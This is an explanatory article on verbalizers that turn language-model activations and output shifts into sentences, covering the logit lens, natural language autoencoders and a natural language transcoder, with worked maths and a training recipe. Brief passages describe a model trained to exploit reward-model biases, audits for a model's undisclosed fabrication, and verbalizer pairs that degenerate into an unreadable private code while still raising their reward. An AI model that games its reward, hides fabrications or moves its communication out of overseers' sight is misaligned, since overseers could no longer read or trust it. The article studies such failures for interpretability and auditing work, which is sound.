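# When verbal explanations of a language model's next-token predictions are faithful

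## Next-token predictions and the models that put them into words

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each token, or small piece of text, that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers this way, one token at a time. To get from the text to the probabilities, the network computes long lists of numbers that people can't interpret just by reading them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these numbers do. One of their newer tools is the verbalizer, a second language model that takes some of the numbers from inside the first and writes a few sentences about them. Most verbalizers describe the model's state at a single point, but a recent kind describes how its next-token prediction changes between an early and a late point in the network.

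Verbal explanations of a model's next-token predictions are easy to read but hard to check. The clearest way to see what they would have to get right is to follow a single prediction from start to finish.

### From a prompt to a prediction

Suppose a language model is given a text that breaks off after the words "the ranks". This example is shortened from one in Anwen Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* (2026), where the text continues "of 1A athletics". The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words usually have their own token, but GPT-2 splits "autoregressive" into "aut" and "oregressive".

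The model then looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. These vectors have 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2 and 896 in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the small open model that Hao studied. The first vector at the position of "ranks" depends only on that word.

The vector then passes through the model's layers, 24 of them in Qwen's case, and each layer adds something to it. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms what has gathered at the position itself. If hₖ is the vector after layer k, then

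hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attentionₖ + MLPₖ

and the last vector, h₂₄, is simply the first one plus everything that the 24 layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as the channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. Any snapshot of it, at one layer and one token position, is an activation. Over the 24 layers the vector at "ranks" has to change its job. It starts out standing for the token "ranks" and must end up standing for whatever comes after it.

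The final step turns 896 numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model normalizes h₂₄, which mostly means rescaling it, and multiplies the result by the output matrix, also known as the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row per token, and the better a row lines up with the vector, the higher that token scores. The raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities; as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole step, the prediction is the softmax of the output matrix times the normalized last vector. For a token i with logit zᵢ,

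pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the entire vocabulary. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that only three tokens existed: "of" with a logit of 5, "and" with 2, and a comma with 1. Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. So "of" gets a probability of 148.4/158.5, or about 94%, "and" just under 5%, and the comma a little under 2%. Only the gaps between logits matter here. Adding 10 to all three would leave every probability where it was.

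To write text, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the whole procedure again.

### Reading a prediction before it is finished

The vectors in the middle of the network have the same number of dimensions as the last one, so a researcher can apply the model's final step to them early. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT* and called the method the logit lens. It applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to the activation after an intermediate layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there.

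With the lens there are two predictions to compare. Below are the three-token figures from above, next to an invented early reading.

| Token | Early logit | Early probability | Late logit | Late probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| of | 2 | 0.422 | 5 | 0.936 |
| and | 2 | 0.422 | 2 | 0.047 |
| , | 1 | 0.155 | 1 | 0.017 |

Only the logit for "of" has changed. It rose above the logit for "and", so "and" lost almost nine-tenths of its probability even though its own logit stayed the same. Anyone who says that a stretch of layers "suppressed" a token should specify whether they mean its logit or its probability.

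Two standard quantities summarize such a table. Entropy measures how spread out a single prediction is:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, which for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives about 10.8. The early prediction in the table has an entropy of 1.02 and the late one 0.27, so the layers in between made the model much more certain. Entropy doesn't depend on which token the model favors, so the late figure would still be 0.27 if "and" had swapped probabilities with the top token.

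The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL divergence) compares two predictions token by token, and so registers that difference:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

With the late prediction as P and the early one as Q, the three terms are 0.745 for "of", −0.103 for "and" and −0.038 for the comma, which add up to about 0.60. Two identical predictions would give 0. The KL divergence is not strictly a distance between predictions, though treating it as one is harmless for most purposes. Swapping P and Q changes the result, in this example to 0.94. Nostalgebraist at first described GPT-2's predictions as moving along a path towards the final one, with the KL divergence as the length remaining, but withdrew that description in an addendum after a reader objected on these grounds.

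In GPT-2's earliest layers, the top tokens shown by the lens were often nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right type, and then increasingly better guesses. On a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, intermediate layers predicted "enormous" or "massive" after "GPT-3, an". After "an aut", their top guess was "oreceptor", though the model's final prediction was the correct "oregressive". The progress was not always gradual. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top guess only in the very last layers.

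As nostalgebraist recognized from the start, the lens assumes that the middle of the network stores information in the format the output matrix uses. A network could rotate its vectors between layers and make exactly the same predictions as GPT-2, yet produce gibberish under the lens. Later variants partly fix this. The tuned lens learns a separate translation into the output format for each layer, and the Jacobian lens calculates how a small change to an activation would affect the output on average. According to Barez and colleagues, the tuned lens tends to skip over the intermediate steps because its translations are fitted to the final prediction.

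All of these repairs still produce a list of tokens with scores. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens. If only "photo" appears in the list, a reader cannot tell whether the model represents photoperiodism or photographs. Lists of whole words can be ambiguous too. If "of" tops the list at "ranks", the model may have recognized the set phrase "the ranks of", or it may have registered only a plural noun, after which "of" is always a reasonable guess. The list fits both accounts equally well and states neither, so a reader cannot tell from it which is right.

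### From lists to sentences

A verbalizer produces statements about a vector. The basic method is to give a language model a prompt containing a placeholder and replace the placeholder's vector with the one under study. The model then continues the prompt as usual. Its output can be whole sentences, can name a topic or relation that no single token expresses, and needs no further decoding.

A verbalizer can also add claims that the vector doesn't support, because it draws on everything it learned about language and the world and will produce a fluent sentence whatever the vector encodes. The lens can produce useless output, but it can't make things up in this way because it only applies one fixed operation taken from the model itself. If a verbalizer describes an activation as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may encode all of that, or it may encode only Mount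 Everest, with the verbalizer adding the rest as a likely continuation. To separate these cases, *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) scores each word by how much its probability rises when the vector is in place, compared with the same prompt without it. This helps identify words that the verbalizer would have written anyway. But a high score shows only that the vector influenced the word, and that influence can make a wrong word more likely as well as a right one.

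Even with better methods, a verbalizer's description may not be faithful to the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, concede that their verbalizer could in principle draw inferences beyond what the activation encodes and describe structure that is not there. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, raise the related possibility that a verbalizer recovers the input text from the activations and then answers from its own general knowledge. Its description would then sound right but reveal nothing about the model beyond its input text.

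The first two methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, both date from early 2024 and do not train the verbalizer. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) patches one activation into an unrelated prompt, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and returns whatever the model writes at the question mark. SelfIE inserts an activation, usually a single one, at a placeholder in a prompt that asks the model to summarize the message there. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced later that year, takes activations and a question and produces an answer. The researchers train its verbalizer on questions whose answers they already know from the text. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) widened that training to about a million varied examples, and its oracles take one or many activations and any question, and produce an answer. The natural language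 autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues takes a single activation and no question, and produces a short text from which another model, the reconstructor, must rebuild the activation. Hao's natural language transcoder (NLT) also uses this pair of models, but it takes only the difference between the residual stream at two points in the network and produces two or three short bullets on what the layers in between did to the prediction.

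The last two methods remove one source of error by not asking the verbalizer a question. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) argues that question-answering verbalizers mix reading the vector with answering the question, so it is impossible to tell which part of an answer came from the vector and which from the verbalizer's prior knowledge. A leading question makes this worse. An oracle asked whether a model represents its user as Russian can give a plausible answer without using the activation, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian does so without that hint.

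An NLT's verbalizer must make sense of a difference between activations, and there is some encouraging evidence from NLAs that a verbalizer can. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on vectors composed from the activations of three words of an analogy, with the missing fourth word as the target. In analogies where verbalizations of the third word's activation alone never mentioned the target, 77–82% of the composed vector's verbalizations did. However, this tested only single words, using vectors built to point at them. The difference between a network's first and last layers is messier, and the result does not show that a verbalizer can describe it in sentences.

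More training may not solve the problem either. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extends NLAs to draw on several layers and positions at once and to make fewer false claims. But on some of the paper's auditing tasks, which test whether an NLA reveals things like an undisclosed fabrication by the model, results improved at first and then got worse with long training.

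Suppose an NLT receives the change at "ranks" and writes that the model strengthened "of" because it recognized a set phrase. Anyone with access to the model can check the logits to see whether "of" gained. Any reader of English can see that "of" suits the context, so this reveals little about the model. Neither the logits nor the context confirms the stated cause. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does. If that is right, a successful reconstruction does not confirm the cause either. Even the claims that are easier to check are often wrong. Of 100 explanations that Hao audited, 20 both suited the context and were right about which tokens had gained and lost. True and false explanations read equally well, so readers need another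 way to decide which to believe.

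## The output shift: what the layers change

Each layer adds something to the residual stream at every token position. The output shift is the total that a stretch of layers adds at one position. If the stretch begins after layer N and ends after layer M, the shift is the later vector minus the earlier one:

Δ = h_M − h_N

This shift equals the sum of all the attention and MLP outputs from layer N + 1 to layer M. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) uses the one-layer version to measure how much a single layer contributes. Hao uses all 24 layers, from just after the embedding to the end of the last layer, so Δ = h₂₄ − h₀, a vector of 896 numbers. Hao started with the whole network, believing that broad claims about a transformer's behavior are easier to make than exact claims about a few of its layers.

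Δ is the sum of the 48 separate additions that the 24 layers make. If layer 20 subtracts a vector that layer 5 added, Δ contains no trace of either step. A verbalizer that receives only Δ can at best describe the net result.

An output shift compares two depths of one model in a single run, with the same weights throughout. It differs from a single activation, such as h₂₄, which still contains whatever the stream held at the start. It also differs from the final prediction, which the model computes from h₂₄ alone and could have reached from many different starting points. The shift does not measure differences between two models. Tsatsos (2026) measured those in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* by running the same prompts through a base model and its successors and comparing their activations at the same layer, which shows what further training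 changed.

"Output shift" also refers to the change in token scores between the two points. The vector and the change in scores can point in opposite directions, though they are easy to confuse.

### Promoted tokens and likely tokens

Suppose that the model is again at "the ranks" and that its vocabulary has only four tokens. The logits below are invented.

| Token | Early logit | Late logit | Logit change | Early probability | Late probability |
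|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ranks | 9 | 0 | −9 | 98.1% | 0.1% |
| the | 5 | 4 | −1 | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| of | 2 | 7 | +5 | 0.1% | 93.5% |
| in | 1 | 3 | +2 | 0.03% | 1.7% |

A promoted token is one whose logit rises between the two points, and a suppressed token is one whose logit falls. The layers promoted "of" and "in" and suppressed "ranks" and "the". Although its logit fell, "the" still ranks second in the final prediction. Someone who saw only the late column would probably list it as promoted, because that column doesn't show how the logit changed. Hao's NLT sometimes made this mistake.

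By probability, though, the layers did raise "the", from 1.8% to 4.7%. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows how both can be true:

change in ln pᵢ = change in zᵢ − change in ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The last term is the same for every token. Here it falls by 1.95, from 9.02 to 7.07, almost entirely because the logit of "ranks" fell sharply. Any token whose logit fell by less than 1.95 therefore gained probability, including "the", whose logit fell by only 1. So the model promoted "the" if we measure by probability, but not if we measure by logits, as Hao does.

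Changes in logits can also mislead, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If we add 2 to all four late logits, they become 2, 6, 9 and 5, and the logit of "the" has risen by 1 instead of falling by 1. A similar shift could occur in a real model if someone added the same vector to every row of the output matrix. All the logits at a position would move by the same amount, and that amount would differ between the early and late points, but the model's predictions would stay the same. The sign of a small logit change therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent output matrices the model has.

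Comparing tokens with each other avoids the problem. "The" began 3 points above "of" and ended 3 below it. It also began 4 points below "ranks" and ended 4 above it. Adding the same constant to every token's score doesn't change these gaps, so "the layers strengthened 'of' relative to 'the'" is a safer claim than "the layers suppressed 'the'". One can also subtract the average change, which is −0.75 here and leaves "the" with a change of −0.25. But in a real vocabulary of more than 150,000 tokens, that average mostly reflects tokens that were never likely predictions.

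### The effect of normalization

It would be convenient to skip the two readings and apply the output matrix directly to Δ. Without the final normalization this would work perfectly, because multiplying a difference by a matrix gives the difference of the two products. Qwen2.5 uses a normalization called RMSNorm, for which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, give the formula

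RMSNorm(h) = w ⊙ h / √(‖h‖²/d + ε)

where d is the number of entries in the vector, w is a learned list of weights that multiply the entries one by one, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from ε, the denominator is the root mean square of the entries, or r for short. It measures the size of a typical entry. Dividing by it discards the vector's length, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out, so doubling every number in h would leave the logits unchanged.

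The early vector, the late vector and Δ generally have different sizes, so normalization divides each by a different r. An example with two-number vectors shows how normalizing Δ can give the wrong sign for the change in a token's logit. Suppose the early vector is (1, 1) and the late one is (2, 14), leaving out w and ε. Suppose also that token A's row in the output matrix is (1, 0), so that its logit is the first number after normalization. The early vector has r = 1, which gives A a logit of 1, and the late vector has r = 10, which gives A a logit of 0.2. A's logit has therefore fallen by 0.8, but normalizing Δ, which is (1, 13), gives A a score of about +0.11. The logit fell even though the layers increased the first number, because they increased the second far more and so made the divisor larger.

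The same Δ can even raise A's logit. If the starting point is (−1, 1), adding (1, 13) gives (0, 14), and A's logit goes from −1 to 0. So which tokens the layers promoted depends on the starting point as well as Δ.

The exact relation follows from the formula, again ignoring ε:

score from Δ = (r_late / r_Δ) × late logit − (r_early / r_Δ) × early logit

This equals the true logit change for every token only if all three vectors have the same size. Hao's lists of rising and falling tokens don't have this problem, because Hao applied the normalization and the output matrix to each of the two vectors separately and then compared the logits. But the NLT's verbalizer receives only Δ, not the two vectors.

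Also, either both vectors or neither should have gone through the final normalization. Taking the late vector after that step and the early one straight from the embedding would mean subtracting an unnormalized vector from a normalized one. Hao defines the shift using the residual stream as it leaves the last layer, before normalization.

### What the embedding looks like through the output matrix

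In the invented table, the early reading strongly favors "ranks", the token the model has just read. This would be a strange prediction, since English hardly ever repeats a noun immediately, but there is good reason to expect it from Hao's model.

Some models use the same matrix to look up token vectors at the start and to score tokens at the end, which is called weight tying. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists the 0.5B model as tied. According to *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), the residual stream in Qwen2.5 starts as only the token's embedding. So at the early point, the lens compares the vector for "ranks" with the vectors of all tokens, including its own.

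For the current token's own row, the score is a sum of squares, each multiplied by one of the weights in w. If those weights are positive, every term raises the score. For any other row, the terms have mixed signs and largely cancel. The current token should therefore usually score highest, although a token with an unusually long vector could score higher.

GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both jobs, and there the expectation holds. *interpreting GPT* reports that the lens, applied to the raw input, gives the current token a probability close to 1. In an online comment, Aryaman Arora likewise described the lens applied to GPT-2's embedding matrix as a "near-perfect autoencoder", meaning that it nearly reproduces its input. Qwen2.5-0.5B's shared matrix suggests that it behaves the same way, but the learned weights in its normalization could weaken the effect. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from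 Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) also warns that the lens is "often brittle" in general.

If the inference is right, the early reading in Hao's experiment mostly identifies the current token and is hardly a prediction. The statement that the layers suppressed "ranks" would then be true, but a similar statement would be true at almost every position in any text, so it would reveal very little about how the model arrived at "of".

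Entropy also becomes a misleading measure of certainty. In the four-token example, the layers take the model from having no prediction for the next word to giving one word a 94% probability, yet entropy rises from 0.10 to 0.28. The early entropy is low only because a token's vector resembles itself.

Starting the shift one layer later could give a quite different list of suppressed tokens, because in GPT-2 the KL divergence from the final prediction dropped abruptly between the raw input and the reading after the first layer. A larger model could also give a quite different list. Hao plans to build the next verbalizer and reconstructor on a 7B model such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If that also became the model under study, the argument from the shared matrix would no longer apply, because Qwen's models from 7B up keep the two matrices separate.

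### How small the early vector is

The whole-network shift is h₂₄ − h₀. If h₀ is tiny compared with h₂₄, the shift nearly equals h₂₄, so a verbalizer meant to read the change is in effect reading the final state.

There are good reasons to suspect this. Liu and colleagues, who surveyed 291 repositories of open models, put the length of an ordinary token's embedding near 1. The stream then tends to grow as layers add to it. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) measured the stream's length at the first position of a text in Llama-3.2-3B and found 1.13 at the embedding, 594 in the middle layers and 248 after the last layer. The paper puts first positions at around 14 times the typical length elsewhere, so an ordinary position in the middle layers would still have a length of about 42.

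The measurements for Qwen2.5 come from larger models than Hao's. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest entries in Qwen2.5's residual stream jump in the early or middle layers and stay high for many layers afterwards. These are maximum values, which can be far from typical. *False Fixed Points* (2025) looked at whole vectors at the last token and found that Qwen2.5-7B's were much longer than Llama-3.1-8B's throughout the network.

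Hao's results allow a rough estimate of the length of Δ in the 0.5B model. After the full training, the reconstructions of Δ had a mean squared error of 2.150 and a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.503. FVE is 1 minus the error divided by the variance of the shifts, so the variance must be 2.150/0.497, or about 4.33. The figures from the earlier stage of training, 3.810 and 0.119, give the same answer. If the error is an average over the 896 numbers, as is usual, each number varies by about √4.33 ≈ 2.1 around its mean, and a typical shift has a length of at least 2.1 × √896, or roughly 62. An embedding of length 1 would be less than a sixtieth of that. If the error is instead a sum over the 896 numbers, the minimum length is only about 2, and the early vector could matter a good deal. The growth in related models makes the first reading much more likely, but measuring the lengths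 of h₀ and h₂₄ would settle it in minutes.

Take the ratio of 1 to 62 as correct. The angle between Δ and h₂₄ is then less than one degree. The formula from the previous part shows what this does to the example, with r_late/r_Δ close to 1 and r_early/r_Δ close to 1/62:

| Token | True logit change | Score from Δ |
|---|---|---|
| ranks | −9 | −0.1 |
| the | −1 | 3.9 |
| of | +5 | 7.0 |
| in | +2 | 3.0 |

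The right-hand column nearly matches the final prediction. "The" scores 3.9 even though its logit fell, and the biggest change, the drop in "ranks", almost disappears. This suggests that an NLT might call final-top tokens promoted simply because the vector it reads favors them most strongly. Hao does not test this explanation.

A token can be "suppressed" without any layer acting against it. The logit for "ranks" drops from 9 to near 0, although its embedding is still in the stream at the end. The final normalization now divides by a number some 60 times larger, so the embedding contributes about 0.15 to the logit instead of 9. An explanation that describes the network as actively rejecting "ranks" might therefore include a step that never happened.

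The layers may not contribute equally to the shift. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), which covers Qwen2.5 among other families, found that the first few and the final layers change the stream much more, relative to its current length, than the layers in between. The stream is usually longest near the end, so a large relative change there is also a large absolute one. A description of the whole-network shift may therefore mostly describe what the last few layers added to the stream.

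To report logit changes correctly, a verbalizer in Hao's setup would have to work out the current token from Δ and allow for its high starting score. This may be possible because later layers can preserve some information about the token. In GPT-2, the lens often ranked the current token in the hundreds or low thousands out of 50,257 even deep in the network. A rare word like "plasma" remained especially detectable, while other tokens were much less so. Starting later, such as at layer 12, would make the task more like the intended one, because the stream's norm should by then be large enough for the subtraction to remove a substantial amount.

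## How a verbalizer of output shifts is trained

Hao's experiment uses three copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. One stays frozen and supplies the output shifts, and the other two become the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Hao trains the pair in two phases, closely following the procedure for NLAs. In the warm start, both models learn from example explanations written by a separate teacher model. In the joint phase, reinforcement learning (RL) trains both models to improve the reconstructions, without examples.

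### The warm start

Each example begins with a piece of text and the output shift at one position in it. Hao applies the logit lens at both ends of the network and gives the teacher the text so far, along with a summary of what the lens shows. Here is that summary for the invented four-token vocabulary from the "ranks" example:

| What the teacher receives | In the example |
|---|---|
| Text so far | "… the ranks" |
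| Top tokens at the early point | ranks, the |
| Top tokens at the late point | of, the |
| Largest logit increases | of (+5), in (+2) |
| Largest logit decreases | ranks (−9), the (−1) |
| Entropy change | from 0.10 to 0.28, so more spread out |
| Margin change | "of" goes from 3 below "the" to 3 above it |

The teacher must answer with exactly two or three short bullets. They should cover what the transformer strengthened, what it suppressed (where the data support such a claim), which ambiguity it resolved and what it prepared to write next. A reasonable answer for the example would be:

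- Strengthened "of" as the continuation, with "in" as a weaker alternative.
- Suppressed a repetition of "ranks".
- Took "ranks" to mean membership of a group, not military grades, and prepared to name the group.

The teacher could copy the first two bullets from the numbers. The claim about military grades is the teacher's own interpretation of the text, and nothing in the numbers supports it. So even a careful teacher produces examples that mix measurements with guesses. A teacher may also misinterpret the measurements, for example by taking the rise in entropy to mean that the layers made the model less certain.

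The verbalizer then learns to write the bullets, and the reconstructor learns to produce the shift from them. The verbalizer receives only Δ, without the text or the numbers, and Δ alone doesn't determine which logits fell. Supervised training still rewards the verbalizer for naming the same token as the teacher. When it can't infer that token from Δ, it does best in training by writing a likely one in the same confident style as the rest. Some confabulation may therefore begin in the warm start, before any RL, though Hao doesn't test this.

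For NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the teacher and gave it only the text. Their prompt asks for the four or five features that matter most for predicting what comes next, and tells Claude to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. They admit that this wording is leading, but they chose it so that the verbalizer would start out writing roughly the kind of text it would later need. In their published example, the text breaks off after "Annals of the Jos", and Claude writes that the name of the Joseon dynasty has to be completed. This is a sensible guess made without any data from the model under study. Hao's teacher has such data, so its claims about strengthened and suppressed tokens are better supported.

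### The joint phase

In the joint phase, the verbalizer writes eight candidate explanations for each shift. The reconstructor turns each one into a vector, and candidates score higher when their vectors are closer to the true shift. Both models then update, and the process repeats with new shifts.

Hao's post doesn't describe how the vectors enter and leave the two models, but the NLA recipe does. As in earlier methods, the activation replaces a placeholder in the verbalizer's prompt, but it is first rescaled to a fixed length. As a rule of thumb, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set this length at the 75th percentile of activation lengths in the chosen layer, which is far longer than an ordinary embedding. They suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers mostly unchanged and reaches the later layers that can use it. The reconstructor processes the explanation inside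 a fixed prompt. Šekrst and Geld point out that its final internal state is that of a model that has just processed a description, not yet the desired activation. A learned linear map, plus a constant vector, converts this state into the reconstruction.

The NLA loss is the average squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction. With the output shift in place of the activation, it becomes

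L = E ‖Δ − R(z)‖²

where z is an explanation that the verbalizer wrote for Δ, R(z) is the vector that the reconstructor produces from it, and E is the average over many shifts and explanations. The reconstructor can reduce this loss by ordinary gradient descent, with the explanations as inputs and the true shifts as targets. The verbalizer can't, because it affects the loss only through its choice of words, and there is no gradient through a discrete choice. It therefore learns by RL, with the reward

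r(Δ, z) = −‖Δ − R(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their open-model NLAs with an algorithm called GRPO, and Hao's description of rewards relative to the group fits the same method. GRPO compares each candidate with the others for the same vector:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the rewards for eight candidates range from −0.30 to −0.44, with a mean of −0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.042. The best candidate gets an advantage of about +1.8 and the worst about −1.5. The update makes the tokens of above-average candidates more likely and those of below-average candidates less likely. In its standard form, GRPO gives every token in an explanation the same advantage, so if one bullet helps the reconstructor enough to raise the explanation's reward above average, a false bullet in the same explanation also becomes more likely.

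Training also requires a choice about whether to rescale the vectors to a common length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale all activations this way before computing the error, so that only direction counts. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* shows that the reward is then −2(1 − cos), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the original and the reconstruction. The reward is 0 for a perfect match, −2 for a vector at right angles and −4 for one that points the opposite way. Hao's average cosine after training was 0.818, which would mean an error of 0.364 on rescaled vectors. Hao reports an error of 2.150, so it must come from shifts at their original length. Hao doesn't say whether the shifts were rescaled during training. If they weren't, the longest ones would dominate the reconstructor's updates, and the text would have to convey length as well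 as direction. The verbalizer's updates would change less, because all eight candidates in a group share one Δ and GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group.

### Why the warm start is necessary

Without a warm start, the reconstructor has not learned to turn text into vectors, so its scores contain no useful information for the verbalizer. Hao gives this as the reason training would not converge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a similar problem with the verbalizer. An untrained copy of the model has never received a mid-network activation in place of a word's embedding, and it outputs nonsense.

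These two problems reinforce each other. If the verbalizer's text has nothing to do with Δ, the reconstructor does best by ignoring the text and always returning the average shift. All eight candidates then get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't update the verbalizer. In practice, the reconstructor's outputs would differ slightly for reasons unrelated to the shift, and dividing by the rewards' tiny standard deviation would turn that noise into full-sized updates.

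Some runs escape this trap without producing useful explanations. In early NLA experiments without a warm start, the text sometimes degenerated into garble while the reconstructions kept improving. The two models were passing information in a code that no one else could read. The loss allows this because it places no requirement on the text.

To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add a penalty to the verbalizer's objective, which for an output shift would be

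r(Δ, z) − β · D(V‖V₀)

Here V is the verbalizer's current distribution over explanations, V₀ is its distribution at the end of the warm start, D is the KL divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's writing moves away from what it learned from the teacher. Bazzani and Mossing, who trained NLAs on the open model Qwen3-8B, set β to 0.01. Hao's post doesn't mention a penalty, though the NLA procedure may have included one.

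Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the logarithm of the error in the reward because a few outlier vectors in Gemma-3-27B caused very large errors. Rescaling the vectors has since made the logarithm unnecessary. In informal tests without it, training was slower, but the writing was considerably better at the same reconstruction score.

NLA explanations keep the format of short paragraphs that they learn from the teacher in the warm start through all of RL. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested whether the content also lasts by changing what the teacher wrote for NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. In one run, every example ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its explanations, but it stopped within 100 RL updates, about an eighth of the run. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence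 that never varies can't help the reconstructor tell activations apart.

In another run, the teacher was told to make every statement false, and RL did much less to correct this. By the end, only 0.7% of the NLA's claims about the text were true, yet it reconstructed activations almost as well as a normally trained NLA. The normal NLA's share of true claims also fell during RL, from 21% to 7.6%. These rates come from one fairly small model and a reduced training set, and this teacher still usually quoted the text's last word correctly, which gave the reconstructor something accurate to use. The contrast between the runs is therefore more informative than the exact rates. RL removed text that wasted space but kept false text that the reconstructor could use.

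An NLT may depend on its teacher in the same way. If the warm-start bullets are wrong about suppressed tokens, we have no reason to expect RL to correct the errors.

### How the two methods differ

| | NLA | NLT |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One activation, rescaled to a fixed length | The output shift h₂₄ − h₀ |
| Layers | One, usually about two-thirds of the way through | All 24 |
| Teacher receives | The text so far | The text so far and the lens readings |
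| Teacher writes | Four or five features useful for prediction | Two or three bullets on what changed |
| Reconstructor | The model's layers up to the chosen one | Depth not given in Hao's post |
| Readability penalty | KL divergence from the warm-started verbalizer | None mentioned in Hao's post |

An NLA can find different things depending on the layer it is trained on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. Explanations from a layer just before the midpoint mentioned these biases as a general phenomenon, while those from a layer two-thirds of the way through named individual biases but not the phenomenon. An NLT for the whole network avoids this choice of layer, but it would miss a concept that the middle layers add and later layers cancel.

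*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* also warns that differences are probably unfamiliar input for an ordinary NLA, because subtraction removes the component that all of a model's activations share. To address this, the paper continued RL on differences between a model's activations and those of its fine-tuned versions. An NLT trains on differences from the beginning, so it shouldn't have this problem. The problem may not have arisen in Hao's setup anyway, because if h₀ is as small as estimated in the previous section, subtracting it removes almost nothing and leaves the shared component of h₂₄ in place.

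The reconstructor's depth mostly affects how much compute it needs. An NLA's reconstructor only has to produce an activation from, say, layer 20, so it doesn't need the later layers. *Exploring generalization in NLAs*, a small replication on Qwen2.5-7B, found that removing them saved a meaningful amount of compute. Under the same rule, an NLT whose shift ends after layer 24 would keep all 24 layers and save nothing.

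Hao doesn't name the training texts either, but the post's examples of difficult input include forum metadata, malformed web text and pages run together, which suggests that the texts were scraped from the web. kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* lists an even split between web text and chat transcripts as the training data for the released NLA on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Hao hopes to use next. An NLT trained only on web pages might do worse on chats.

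### What the training costs

Most of the compute goes to generating text. For Bazzani and Mossing's warm start, the teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote half a million explanations, one for each of five positions in 100,000 documents. In RL, each update used 256 activations with eight candidate explanations each, or 2,048 explanations. Over 500 updates, that makes about a million explanations of up to 150 tokens, and the reconstructor had to process all of them.

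Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that RL on the larger Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours. They also found that reconstruction improves roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the run adds about the same gain but takes twice as much compute as the previous doubling.

Hao's model is about a fiftieth the size of Gemma-3-27B, and two or three short bullets take less compute to generate than an NLA's paragraphs. In the post, Hao gives no figure for the compute used, but says the planned step to 7B models needs a significant amount and asks readers who have compute to get in touch. Shorter explanations would help reduce the compute needed. In *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming*, subtracting 0.002 from the reward for every token cut the length of explanations by about 40% with a fairly small loss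 in reconstruction.

### What the reward leaves out

The joint phase includes no check that a token described as promoted in an explanation was actually promoted. The teacher receives the lens readings during the warm start, but the reward does not use them. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* makes the same criticism of NLAs, whose reward depends only on whether the reconstructor can decode the text and never penalizes an unfaithful claim.

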